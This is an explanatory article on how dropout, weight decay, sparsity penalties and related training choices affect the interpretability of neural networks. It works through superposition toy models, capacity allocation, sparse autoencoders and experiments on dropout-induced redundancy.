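# How dropout, weight decay, sparsity penalties and other training choices affect the legibility of neural networks

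## What makes a neural network legible, and what can a regularizer change?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training procedure starts from random weights and adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that developers therefore design how a model learns without choosing what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain a trained network in terms of its own parts.

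A neural network's legibility is how easily a person or an automated tool can explain what its parts do and confirm the explanation with a test. It depends partly on how the developer trained the network.

### The parts of a transformer

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It then passes the sum through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activity on that input.

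Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes updates from the stream and adds them to it. If h is the stream entering a standard layer, the layer computes h′ = h + Attention(h) and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for each available position and adds in a weighted mix of their contents. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the weight matrix W₁ feeds a wide row of neurons, σ is the nonlinear function, W₂ converts the neurons' activities into a vector for the stream, and b₁ and b₂ are learned constants.

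Because the activation function σ acts on each MLP neuron separately, a single neuron is a natural unit to inspect. No such function acts on the individual numbers in the residual stream. Barez and colleagues note that a feature there may lie along any direction, so it may not correspond to any single number.

Training requires a measure of error, called the loss. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and its usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the average loss. Because the loss depends only on the predictions, two networks with quite different internals can have the same loss, and one may be much easier to read than the other.

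### Where a network keeps a concept

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this token is inside a quotation". The representation is localized if one or a few neurons encode the feature, and distributed if a pattern over many neurons encodes it. A monosemantic neuron responds to one concept, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones.

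Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Redundancy means storing the same feature in several places. People often confuse the two, so the table below shows the difference using an invented network of two neurons (four in the last row). Each cell lists the neurons' activities when only that feature is present. Activities can be negative, which keeps the arithmetic short.

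| Arrangement | French text | Inside a quotation | Contains a date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | absent |
| Polysemantic, no superposition | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | absent |
| Superposition | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Redundant, not mixed | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | absent |

In the polysemantic row, both neurons respond to both features. Both features can still be recovered, because the sum of the two activities depends only on French and the difference only on quotation. The network has a separate direction for each feature, but these directions don't line up with individual neurons. In the superposition row, three features share two neurons and interfere with each other. If all three are present at once, the activities cancel to (0, 0), the same as if none were present. This scheme works only if the features rarely occur together.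 In the redundant row, every neuron has one clear meaning, and removing any single neuron destroys no information.

So a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition. Barez and colleagues treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) lists several other routes to polysemanticity, including the rotation shown in the table and redundant coding under noise.

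### What a regularizer adds

A regularizer is anything added to training, beyond fitting the data, that favours some solutions over others. The general form is

training loss = task loss + λ × penalty

where the task loss is the prediction error described above and λ sets how much prediction the developer will give up for a smaller penalty. At λ = 0 training is ordinary. If λ is very large, the network does little except keep the penalty small.

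Weight decay acts on the weights. The penalty is half the sum of their squares, whose slope at any weight w is w itself. With a step size η, each training step therefore multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, on top of the correction from the task loss. At a step size of 0.001 and λ = 0.1 a weight loses one part in ten thousand per step, which is little, but over many steps a weight that does nothing for the predictions fades away. (AdamW, a widely used optimizer, applies this shrinkage directly to the weights and leaves it out of the loss.)

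An L1 activity penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the neurons' activities. It might matter for legibility because it is lower when a single neuron carries French text. The penalty is then 1, compared with 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.42 in the polysemantic row of the table, whereas a penalty on squared activity would be 1 in both cases. The L1 penalty also pushes small activities toward zero as strongly as large ones, so it can make them exactly zero.

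A limit on nonzero weights caps the number of connections in a network. The count of nonzero weights has no useful gradient for training to follow, so developers enforce the limit directly. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step and set the rest to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They started with a dense network and gradually tightened the limit until about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero in their sparsest models.

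Dropout changes the task loss itself instead of adding a penalty term. It sets a random share of neurons to zero at each training step, so the network has to predict well on average over many random deletions. A feature represented by a single neuron is lost whenever dropout zeroes that neuron. This presumably favors keeping copies of the feature in other neurons, but only experiments can show whether real networks do so.

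### How researchers measure legibility

A model has far too many neurons for people to interpret one by one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore used GPT-4 to write a short description of each neuron from texts on which the neuron was active. A model then predicted the neuron's activity, token by token, from the description alone. The automated interpretability score was the correlation between predicted and real activity.

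*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) used a simpler version. GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 neurons and then predicted which of 20 unseen examples would activate that neuron. Half of the examples did, so random guessing would score 0.5 on average.

A description of a neuron can score well and still be inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited GPT-4's neuron descriptions and found them far from faithful, even for the top 0.6 percent of neurons, which GPT-4 itself had rated as well explained.

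A scorer can also get the right answer from the test items alone, without using the description. In one common format, a language model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored runs for 500 units of GPT-2 small and found that simply counting the marked tokens gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that did the official scoring averaged 0.838.

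The scores still carry some information. On text windows cut at random places, which removed one of these giveaways, a scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 using the right descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones. But small differences in score between two models are suspect unless someone has run this kind of control. Even a sound score covers only one neuron at a time, and it doesn't show how the network computes that neuron's activity or whether anything downstream depends on it.

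Circuit size measures the computation more directly. A circuit is a set of units and connections that together perform one task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small Python tasks, such as choosing whether a single or double quotation mark should close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reaches a target loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent on the right answer. The search learns an on/off switch for every unit and minimises task loss and circuit size together. It holds switched-off units at their average activity instead of setting them to zero. Replacing a unit's activity with zero or an average is called ablation.

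A circuit should also be faithful, meaning that it matches the computation the full network performs. In an example from Korznikov and colleagues, their small model assigns "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The model keeps 95 percent of that probability when every MLP neuron except 11 is silenced, and 20 percent when only those 11 are silenced. The 11 neurons are therefore nearly sufficient, but something outside them also supports the answer.

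Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. A small circuit may still contain units that nobody can interpret. Their search often leaves in units that do nothing, so the measured size partly reflects the quality of the search. They also warn that merging units that look redundant can hide superposition. A unit with an obvious role in a task about quotation marks may play other roles in the rest of the data.

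### Sparse autoencoders as an instrument

When features do not line up with neurons, researchers usually turn to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second network, trained after the first one is finished, that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Bereska and colleagues use the basic form. The SAE takes a vector of activations x, computes a longer vector of codes z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b), and rebuilds the original as x′ = W_dec·z. Each column of W_dec is one learned feature direction, and the matching entry of z is how strongly that feature is present. Training minimises

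‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁

so the SAE must rebuild x accurately while keeping the total of its codes small. A person or a language model then looks at the texts that activate each feature most and gives it a name. The L1 penalty here acts on the SAE's codes. It leaves the original network exactly as it was, unlike an L1 penalty during the network's own training.

Bereska and colleagues use the learned features to measure superposition. They compute each feature's share p of the total code activity, take the entropy H = −Σ p ln p, and treat e^H as the effective number of features. Four equally used features count as 4, but if one takes 97 percent of the activity and the others take 1 percent each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing e^H by the number of neurons gives features per neuron, and a value above 1 indicates superposition. In toy models, where the true value is known, the measure correlated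 with it at 0.94.

Features are harder to recover from real networks. Barez and colleagues report that retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its features, and that in a badly tuned SAE 10 to 50 percent of the features never or almost never activate. Korznikov and colleagues tested an SAE on a model they had built so that each MLP output is exactly the sum of 8 vectors out of 8,192. Even when the SAE had the right number of features and the right sparsity, the average cosine similarity between a true vector and the closest SAE feature was only 0.465, where 1 would mean the same direction.

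Differences in activation scale can also distort comparisons between regularizers. If a network's activations and their codes are all halved, the reconstruction error falls to a quarter but the L1 term falls only to a half, so the same λ penalizes the codes more heavily relative to the error. A regularizer that only shrinks activations could therefore seem to reduce the number of features, unless the researcher rescales the activations first.

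### Edits, and why the measures disagree

The most practical test of legibility is to change part of the network and observe the effect. Korznikov and colleagues set the hunger neuron in the "eat" circuit to a strongly negative value. The probabilities of "eat", "eating" and "ate" dropped sharply, while those of unrelated verbs such as "spin" rose. A good edit changes the intended behaviour without affecting others, so researchers have to measure both.

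Edits also provide limited evidence about how a model works. Barez and colleagues stress that finding a mechanism, even with causal evidence, does not guarantee control over the behaviour, partly because other components can compensate for the one that changed. A successful edit also does not show that every relevant mechanism has been found. For example, pushing a model along one direction may make it refuse requests, but the model may also represent refusal in other ways that nobody has identified yet.

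In the invented network, these measures can give conflicting results for the same model. In the redundant row, every neuron is easy to describe and the SAE statistic is a low 0.5 features per neuron, yet deleting one "French" neuron doesn't remove the concept because the other copy still works. In the polysemantic row, a description that names one concept misses half of what each neuron does. However, the SAE statistic is 1, so there is no superposition, and subtracting the right direction removes French without affecting quotation. Which row is more legible depends on whether the goal is to name neurons or edit concepts.

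Any such comparison also has to account for how well each network predicts, since a network that predicts badly may be simple because it does less. A loss-matched comparison uses two models that predict equally well, whatever their size or training compute. Korznikov and colleagues compared their sparse model with an ordinary model of equal loss and another of equal width, which helps separate the effect of sparsity from that of having more neurons.

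### The trained model as a choice

Most interpretability work tries to interpret a network after it has been trained. But developers choose the dropout rate, weight decay, activation function and number of connections before training, usually with loss and speed in mind. An early sign that such choices affect legibility came in 2023, when OpenAI reported alongside its neuron descriptions that training models with different activation functions improved the explanation scores.

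Barez and colleagues describe a growing line of research that builds models to be readable from the start. The case for this research would be weaker if ordinary networks were already readable enough, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think they may be. The practical question is whether changing settings such as dropout, weight decay and sparsity penalties would make a network easier to read and edit, and how much capability the network would lose and how much extra compute the change would require.

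## Why do networks store several concepts in one neuron?

Storing several concepts in one neuron can lower a network's loss when the concepts are useful, rarely occur together and outnumber the neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account, based on training networks small enough to understand completely. Researchers disagree about how far superposition explains polysemantic neurons in real networks, and neurons can also take on several meanings when there are enough of them to represent each concept separately. In the toy model, however, researchers can calculate exactly when sharing neurons lowers the loss and how a penalty changes the result.

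### The toy model

The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues call a feature sparse if it is rarely present. This is a property of the data, so it differs from the sparsity that a developer imposes on activations or weights. The network squeezes the n features into a smaller number m of hidden units and then tries to rebuild them:

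h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i. The network uses the same weights to encode and decode the features, and b holds one learned constant per feature. The loss is the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the feature's importance.

Without the ReLU, the loss has roughly this form:

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², with the second sum over pairs i ≠ j

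The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second sum is interference, which rises as the features' directions overlap. In this linear network, representing an extra feature never lowers the first sum enough to offset the interference it adds, so the network represents only the m most important features.

A ReLU can remove some of the interference between features. If only feature 1 is present and feature 2 points the opposite way, the overlap pushes the output for feature 2 below zero, and the ReLU resets it to the correct value, zero. A negative bias lets the ReLU remove small positive overlaps too. Interference then causes most of its errors when several features are present together, which seldom happens if each one is rare.

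Elhage and colleagues trained a model with five features and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was always present, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the model stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it stored all five in a pentagon.

A network can switch abruptly between leaving a feature out, storing it with another feature in one neuron, and giving it its own neuron. "Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates this with models that have two features but only one hidden unit. The experiment varied how often the features occurred, and varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. Depending on these settings, the second feature was not represented, shared the unit with the first, or had the unit to itself. The loss formulas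 explain why the first set of conditions gives way sharply to the next. Each arrangement's loss changes smoothly, but where two loss curves cross, the best solution switches from one arrangement to the other.

### Two features and one unit

A simpler version has two equally important features. Each is present with probability p, independently of the other, and has value 1 when present.

A dedicated code uses W = (1, 0). It reconstructs the first feature perfectly but carries no information about the second, so the best estimate of the second is the constant p, which has an average squared error of p(1 − p).

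A shared code uses W = (1, −1) with no bias. The hidden unit is +1 when only the first feature is present and −1 when only the second is, and the output after the ReLU is correct in both cases. When both features are present, their contributions cancel, the network outputs (0, 0), and the squared error is 2. This happens with probability p², so the average loss is 2p².

Sharing is better when 2p² < p(1 − p), which means p < 1/3. The table gives the values at p = 0.1, including those for a code that stores nothing and guesses p for both features.

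| Code | W | Task loss | ‖W‖² | Average size of h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | (0, 0) | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Dedicated | (1, 0) | 0.09 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Shared | (1, −1) | 0.02 | 2 | 0.18 |

Storing several features in one neuron depends on reading them out nonlinearly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, compares ways of recovering two features from one dimension. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers almost all the variance of both, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A linear probe used to interpret a network can therefore miss information that the network itself can use.

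### What a penalty does to the example

Adding a penalty λ‖W‖², which is the same as weight decay up to a factor of one half, makes the total loss 0.09 + λ for the dedicated code and 0.02 + 2λ for the shared code. The dedicated code therefore has the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.07. With an L1 penalty on activity instead, λ times the average size of h, the totals are 0.09 + 0.10λ and 0.02 + 0.18λ, so the dedicated code has the lower loss once λ exceeds 0.875.

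In both cases the hidden unit now has one meaning, but only because the network has stopped storing the other feature, and the task loss rises from 0.02 to 0.09. With only one hidden unit, the network cannot give each feature its own dimension, so it has to drop one for the unit to have a single meaning.

The useful range of λ is also narrow. Above 0.09 for the weight penalty, or 0.9 for the activity penalty, the empty code has the lowest total and the network stores neither feature. For the weight penalty, the dedicated code has the lowest total only when λ is between p(1 − 3p) and p(1 − p), a range of width 2p². For rare features, a penalty strong enough to stop the sharing is therefore almost strong enough to keep the network from storing either feature. At p = 0.01, the range runs from 0.0097 to 0.0099.

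These thresholds apply when the weights are fixed at 0, 1 or −1. If training can also shrink the weights, the weight penalty no longer favours the dedicated code. At λ = 0.08, weights of about 0.70 and −0.70 with a bias of 0.06 give the shared code a total of 0.138, compared with 0.152 for the best dedicated code. This is because, without the ReLU and with the best biases, the two codes have the same error whenever their ‖W‖² is the same. Adding the ReLU helps only the shared code, by removing its negative outputs. So in this example a squared-weight penalty shrinks the shared representation without separating the two features.

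The activity penalty has more support. Elhage and colleagues report that adding an L1 penalty on hidden activity removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. They think the penalty removes features below some threshold of importance, which matches what happens in the two-feature case. They expected it to work in real networks too, but to reduce performance greatly, because language models store information about many things that come up extremely rarely.

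### Capacity as a budget

With more than two features, listing codes by hand becomes impractical. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the problem as dividing a budget. The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension it gets:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself. A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap lowers it. The capacities are 1 and 0 in the dedicated code above, and ½ and ½ in the shared code. Three unit-length directions spread evenly around a plane each have a capacity of ⅔. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

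In the best allocation, each small amount of capacity goes to the feature where it lowers the loss the most. Features that share dimensions must therefore all have the same marginal benefit, since otherwise moving capacity from one to another would lower the loss further. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if its marginal benefit is still above that common level once it has one. If its marginal benefit is below that level even at zero capacity, it gets no capacity.

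Whether features share dimensions depends on how the benefit changes as a feature gets more of a dimension. If returns diminish, the first half of a dimension is worth more than the second, so splitting dimensions between features makes sense. With increasing returns, splitting never helps, and each feature gets a whole dimension or none. Scherlis and colleagues found diminishing returns when features are rare and increasing returns when they are common.

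They solved one case exactly. Their network has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, using too few squaring neurons. With independent features scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

(k − 1) Σ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², again with i ≠ j in the second sum

where k is the average of xᵢ⁴. Rare features have a large k, because a variable that is usually zero has to take big values to keep its variance at 1. A large k makes errors in a feature's own strength expensive compared with interference. Features share dimensions only if k is above 3. For a feature that is uniformly distributed around zero when present, k = 1.8/p, so sharing requires p < 0.6.

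At p = 0.1, k is 18, and features above some importance level v* each get a full dimension. Features between about 12 percent of v* and v* share dimensions, and the network does not represent less important ones. At p = 0.01, the lower limit drops to about 1 percent of v*. When features are rarer, a wider range of them therefore share dimensions, though the most important can still have their own. The cut-off differs from the 1/3 in the two-feature example because the task and the feature values differ, but both models predict more sharing as features get rarer.

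How features share capacity also affects how hard a network is to read. Scherlis and colleagues proved that when a network uses its full capacity, its features fall into blocks and interfere only with others in the same block. Elhage's models tend to form many small blocks, so in a suitable set of axes each neuron mixes only a few features. The squaring network forms one large block, so each neuron mixes many. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained versions of Elhage's model run close to the capacity limit, and proves that at the limit each feature must belong to a single block.

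Scaling or rotating all the directions together leaves every capacity unchanged, so a regularizer that shrinks W evenly will not make features share less. To reduce sharing, it has to change the relative benefits of representing different features or the relative penalties on different arrangements.

### How much a network can gain by sharing

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, derive mathematical bounds on the benefit of superposition. They define a code's gain as how much it lowers the loss compared with outputting zero everywhere. To make the analysis tractable, they replace the ReLU with an odd power, t^q, and leave out the bias. They also assume that all features are equally important, independent, and distributed symmetrically around zero.

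If each feature occurs with probability p and features do not share neurons, the best gain with m hidden units grows in proportion to pm. Removing the nonlinearity gives the same limit, even if directions overlap. With sharing and a power q greater than 1, the gain can grow in proportion to pm^q, provided there are more than m^q features and p is below about m^(−q). This growth rate is provably the best possible for any code. For q = 3 and ten hidden units, sharing could multiply the gain by roughly 100, up to constants that the theorem does not specify.

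The proof relies on the fact that small numbers shrink when raised to a power. A space with m dimensions can hold m^q unit-length directions whose pairwise overlaps are all at most some constant divided by √m. Raising an overlap of 0.3 to the third power reduces it to 0.027, while a feature's overlap with itself stays at 1. The nonlinearity therefore suppresses most of the interference and keeps the signal. For more common features, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, and the exact gain is still an open problem.

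This result suggests how much a network might lose if a regularizer forbade sharing. It is an upper limit, reached only by an ideal network. The proof uses highly structured codes that Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt gradient descent finds, and a trained network that shares less efficiently has less to lose. Their loss function also has no penalty term, so the theorem does not predict how strong a penalty would have to be to prevent sharing.

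### When features line up with neurons

For individual neurons to be legible, concepts' directions must line up with the neuron axes as well as overlap little. In Elhage's basic model, the output depends on W only through WᵀW, and rotating all the directions together changes neither the output nor ‖W‖². The model therefore doesn't rule out the rotated, polysemantic arrangement in the earlier table. Lining the directions up with neurons requires something that distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions.

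A nonlinearity in the hidden layer can encourage features to align with individual neurons, but rare features can still share a neuron. Elhage and colleagues trained models with ten features and five hidden ReLU neurons. When each feature was present at least about half the time, every neuron represented one feature and the model ignored the other five features. When each was present 5 to 8 percent of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic, meaning each represented more than one feature.

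*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about alignment when there are enough neurons. Take two independent factors, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position, each uniform between −1 and 1. A neuron whose activity can't be negative needs a constant offset large enough to cancel its lowest possible input. A neuron that carries only the first factor, e₁, needs an offset of 1. A neuron that carries 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ can receive an input as low as −1.4, so it needs an offset of 1.4.

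The larger offset raises energy use, defined as average squared activity. Two neurons that each carry one factor use a total of 2 × (1/3 + 1²) = 2.67. A pair that carries the same information in mixed form, 0.8e₁ − 0.6e₂ and 0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂, uses 2 × (1/3 + 1.4²) = 4.59. The theorem rules out mixing in the minimum-energy code, but several neurons may still carry the same factor.

The theorem has demanding assumptions:

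- The factors are independent, with mean zero, equal variance and the same symmetric range.
- Activities are non-negative and are a linear function of the factors plus an offset.
- The total variance of the activities is fixed, so the network cannot save energy by going silent.

A second version drops the last condition and gives the network only a mixture of the factors. It assumes instead that the mixing matrix has orthogonal columns of equal length, that a linear read-out reconstructs the data exactly, and that the squared read-out weights add up to a fixed total. Exact linear reconstruction needs at least as many neurons as factors, so superposition never arises.

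The second theorem needs the linearity assumption. The published version omitted it, and Whittington and colleagues later corrected the paper with a counterexample. In the counterexample, four neurons carry the positive and negative parts of (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and (e₁ − e₂)/√2. Every neuron mixes both factors, yet the code uses half the energy of the best linear one. Splitting e₁ and e₂ into positive and negative parts would use exactly the same energy, so minimizing energy does not favor neurons with one meaning for this kind of code. Since ReLU neurons can easily compute positive and negative parts, the theorem offers no guarantee for ordinary networks.

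In experiments on small linear networks with six factors, Whittington and colleagues found that each factor got its own neurons when they combined non-negativity with penalties on squared activity and squared weights. Leaving out any one of the three produced neurons that mixed factors. Deep ReLU networks also separated the factors, but only in the later layers when the inputs were a nonlinear distortion of the factors.

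The range of the factors may matter more than whether they are independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for this family of linear networks and emphasizes range. That fits the argument about offsets, because the offset depends only on how low the mixed input can go. If two factors never reach their extremes together, mixing them needs a smaller offset and so uses less energy.

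### Which regularizers should help?

The predicted effect of weight decay depends on the data. In Whittington's networks, it supports the activity penalty by keeping the network from shrinking its activities and compensating with larger read-out weights. But when features outnumber units and tend to occur together, weight decay should favour more sharing. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the toy autoencoder to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in stretches of Wikipedia text. "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so an overlap between their directions helps the network reconstruct both.

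Weight decay would encourage a network to store the main patterns of co-occurrence among features because this requires a smaller ‖W‖². Giving each of n features a direction of length 1 makes ‖W‖² about n, while a code that keeps only the m main patterns needs just m. In Prieto and colleagues' experiments, words clustered by meaning when the network had 200 hidden units. The clusters weakened at 800 units and returned when the researchers added weight decay. Weight decay would therefore not give each word its own neuron, although clusters of related words may be easier to understand than random mixtures.

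Whether an L1 activity penalty favours one neuron per feature depends on how often features occur together. When only one feature is present at a time, the penalty favours using a single neuron for it, as in the earlier French-text example. When two factors are always present and vary uniformly between −1 and 1, the penalty favours mixing them evenly across two neurons, because this gives a total average activity of 0.94, compared with 1 for separate neurons. In Whittington and colleagues' simulations, sparsity penalties failed to separate independent factors of this kind, but an L1 activity penalty did separate categories when exactly one was present at a time. Language features presumably resemble the categories more than the factors, since most are absent from most text, but many can still be present at once.

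None of these models can predict what value of λ would work in a language model. That would require knowing how important each feature is and how often it occurs, and nobody has a list of a language model's features to measure. The calculations also compare the best possible codes, but training may produce a worse one.

The effect of dropout is even harder to predict, because none of these loss functions includes the random deletion of units. Bereska and colleagues interpret dropout as a constraint on capacity, because backup copies of a feature use up dimensions and leave room for fewer distinct features. If so, dropout should reduce superposition, but it could also spread each remaining feature over more neurons.

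## Does dropout spread concepts across neurons?

Dropout leads networks to store the same information in several neurons, and in small experiments it also reduces the number of distinct features they represent. Its effect on individual neurons is less clear. In one set of experiments, more neurons had a single meaning at high dropout rates, but an argument from coding theory implies there should be fewer. The question now matters somewhat less in practice for large language models, because many developers no longer use dropout in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

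### Why dropout rewards redundancy

Suppose dropout deletes each neuron with probability q, independently of the others. If only one neuron conveys a feature, the network loses that feature with probability q. If either of two neurons can convey it, the network loses it only when dropout deletes both, which has probability q². At a dropout rate of 20 percent, the network loses a feature with one copy 20 percent of the time, a feature with two copies 4 percent of the time, and a feature with three copies 0.8 percent of the time.

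A network can also protect a feature by spreading it over neurons that carry other features. The table compares the options for two features. It assumes that the network reads the features back with the same weights that encoded them, as in Elhage's toy model but without the ReLU. It also assumes that dropout multiplies the surviving activities by 1/(1 − q), as most implementations do to keep the average unchanged. The last column gives the average squared error, summed over both features, that 20 percent dropout causes when only French is present.

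| Arrangement | French text | Inside a quotation | Error from dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.25 |
| Mixed over two neurons | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.25 |
| Two clean copies | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) | 0.125 |
| Mixed over four neurons | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.125 |

Mixing two features over two neurons halves the error in the French reading but adds false readings of "inside a quotation", and the total error stays the same. Doubling the number of neurons halves the total, whether each neuron carries a copy of one feature or a mixture of both. When the feature directions are spread evenly over the neurons, the total error is q/(1 − q) times the number of features per neuron, where q is the probability of dropping a neuron. With q = 0.2, three features on two neurons would have an error of 0.375,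 in addition to their usual interference.

So in this simple case dropout favours fewer features per neuron, but it doesn't matter whether each neuron has one meaning. With a ReLU or a bias, dropout could favour or disfavour neurons with one meaning.

Training with dropout also doesn't reward a network for making more copies than the dropout rate requires. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They used dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent to train networks that classified handwritten digits, then deleted more and more of the networks' neurons. Training accuracy barely fell until the share of deleted neurons reached the dropout rate used in training.

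Beyond that point, networks that had memorized random labels soon broke down, while those trained on correct labels held up much better, and about equally well at all three dropout rates. Their extra robustness presumably came more from regularities in the data than from dropout.

### Clean copies or mixed neurons?

In *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018), Gale, Martin and Bowers counted neurons that each picked out one class. Their networks had one hidden layer and learned to sort 500 binary strings, each 500 bits long, into ten classes. Strings in the same class shared a pattern in one block of bits, and the rest of each string was random. A hidden neuron counted as a local code if its activity clearly separated every string in one class from all the others. The table gives averages over at least 220 trained networks for each dropout rate.

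| Dropout rate | 0% | 20% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of local codes | 18.4 | 16.1 | 20.7 | 34.5 | 73.8 |

Local codes became much more common only above 50 percent dropout, while Gale and colleagues put the usual range at 20 to 50 percent. At 20 percent, the average number of local codes fell by more than chance would explain, given how many networks there were. At 90 percent, individual networks had anywhere from 0 to 125 local codes.

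An average of 73.8 local codes for ten classes is about seven per class, which is why Gale and colleagues think dropout encourages duplicates. They argue that with 20 percent dropout, a fully distributed code loses a fifth of its information every time, while a local code is lost completely 20 percent of the time and is otherwise intact. Duplicates can preserve the information when one local code is dropped.

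The data made local codes unusually easy to learn because the shared block gave the network a shortcut to the class. When Gale and colleagues randomly switched off bits in that block, local codes became rarer, and they disappeared once about 40 percent of the bits were off. Very few local codes appeared when the output layer had one neuron per class, the usual design for image classifiers. The experiment shows that dropout can produce clean duplicates, but not that it usually does.

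Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, expect the opposite effect on single neurons. They treat a layer as a noisy channel with capacity C, the amount of information it could carry without dropout. Without error correction, each dropout layer destroys a share q of the remaining capacity, leaving about C(1 − q)^N after N layers. If the network learns to correct errors, it can carry about C(1 − q) through every layer. With 20 percent dropout and ten layers, error correction raises the remaining capacity from about 11 percent of the original to about 80 percent.

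Marshall and Kirchner argue that this pressure discourages a monosemantic code, because deleting a neuron then deletes its feature. But their argument assumes only one neuron per feature, so it doesn't rule out the duplicates that Gale and colleagues found. A network does need enough neurons to hold those duplicates. At 20 percent dropout, keeping three copies of each feature reduces the chance of losing it to 0.8 percent, but leaves room for only a third as many features.

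A network can protect features against dropout with fewer neurons if some neurons mix features. Suppose one neuron is +1 when feature A is present and −1 when it is absent, a second neuron does the same for feature B, and a third, polysemantic neuron holds the product of the two. If dropout sets any one of them to zero, the other two determine the missing value. Three neurons therefore protect two features against any single deletion, while duplicating each feature's neuron would take four.

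This code works because a zero shows that dropout deleted the neuron. A ReLU neuron can also be zero because its feature is absent, so real networks may gain less from mixing than the capacity formula suggests.

Marshall and Kirchner's experiments support the redundancy part of their argument. They trained an autoencoder on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at several dropout rates. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the activations and its eigenvalues, which give the variance along each principal direction. They then fitted a power law in which the k-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to k^α. A more negative α means most of the variation lies along fewer directions, as it would in a redundant code. Higher dropout generally made α more negative.

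However, rotating the activations relative to the neurons leaves every eigenvalue unchanged, so the measure doesn't distinguish clean copies of one concept from neurons that mix several. The claim that dropout makes neurons polysemantic therefore rests on the theoretical argument.

### Fewer features, stored more safely

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022) measured redundancy more directly. They trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons either to copy the first of two input bits or to report whether the bits differed. For pairs of neurons, they estimated how much information about the next layer either neuron alone could provide. This shared information increased with dropout on both tasks.

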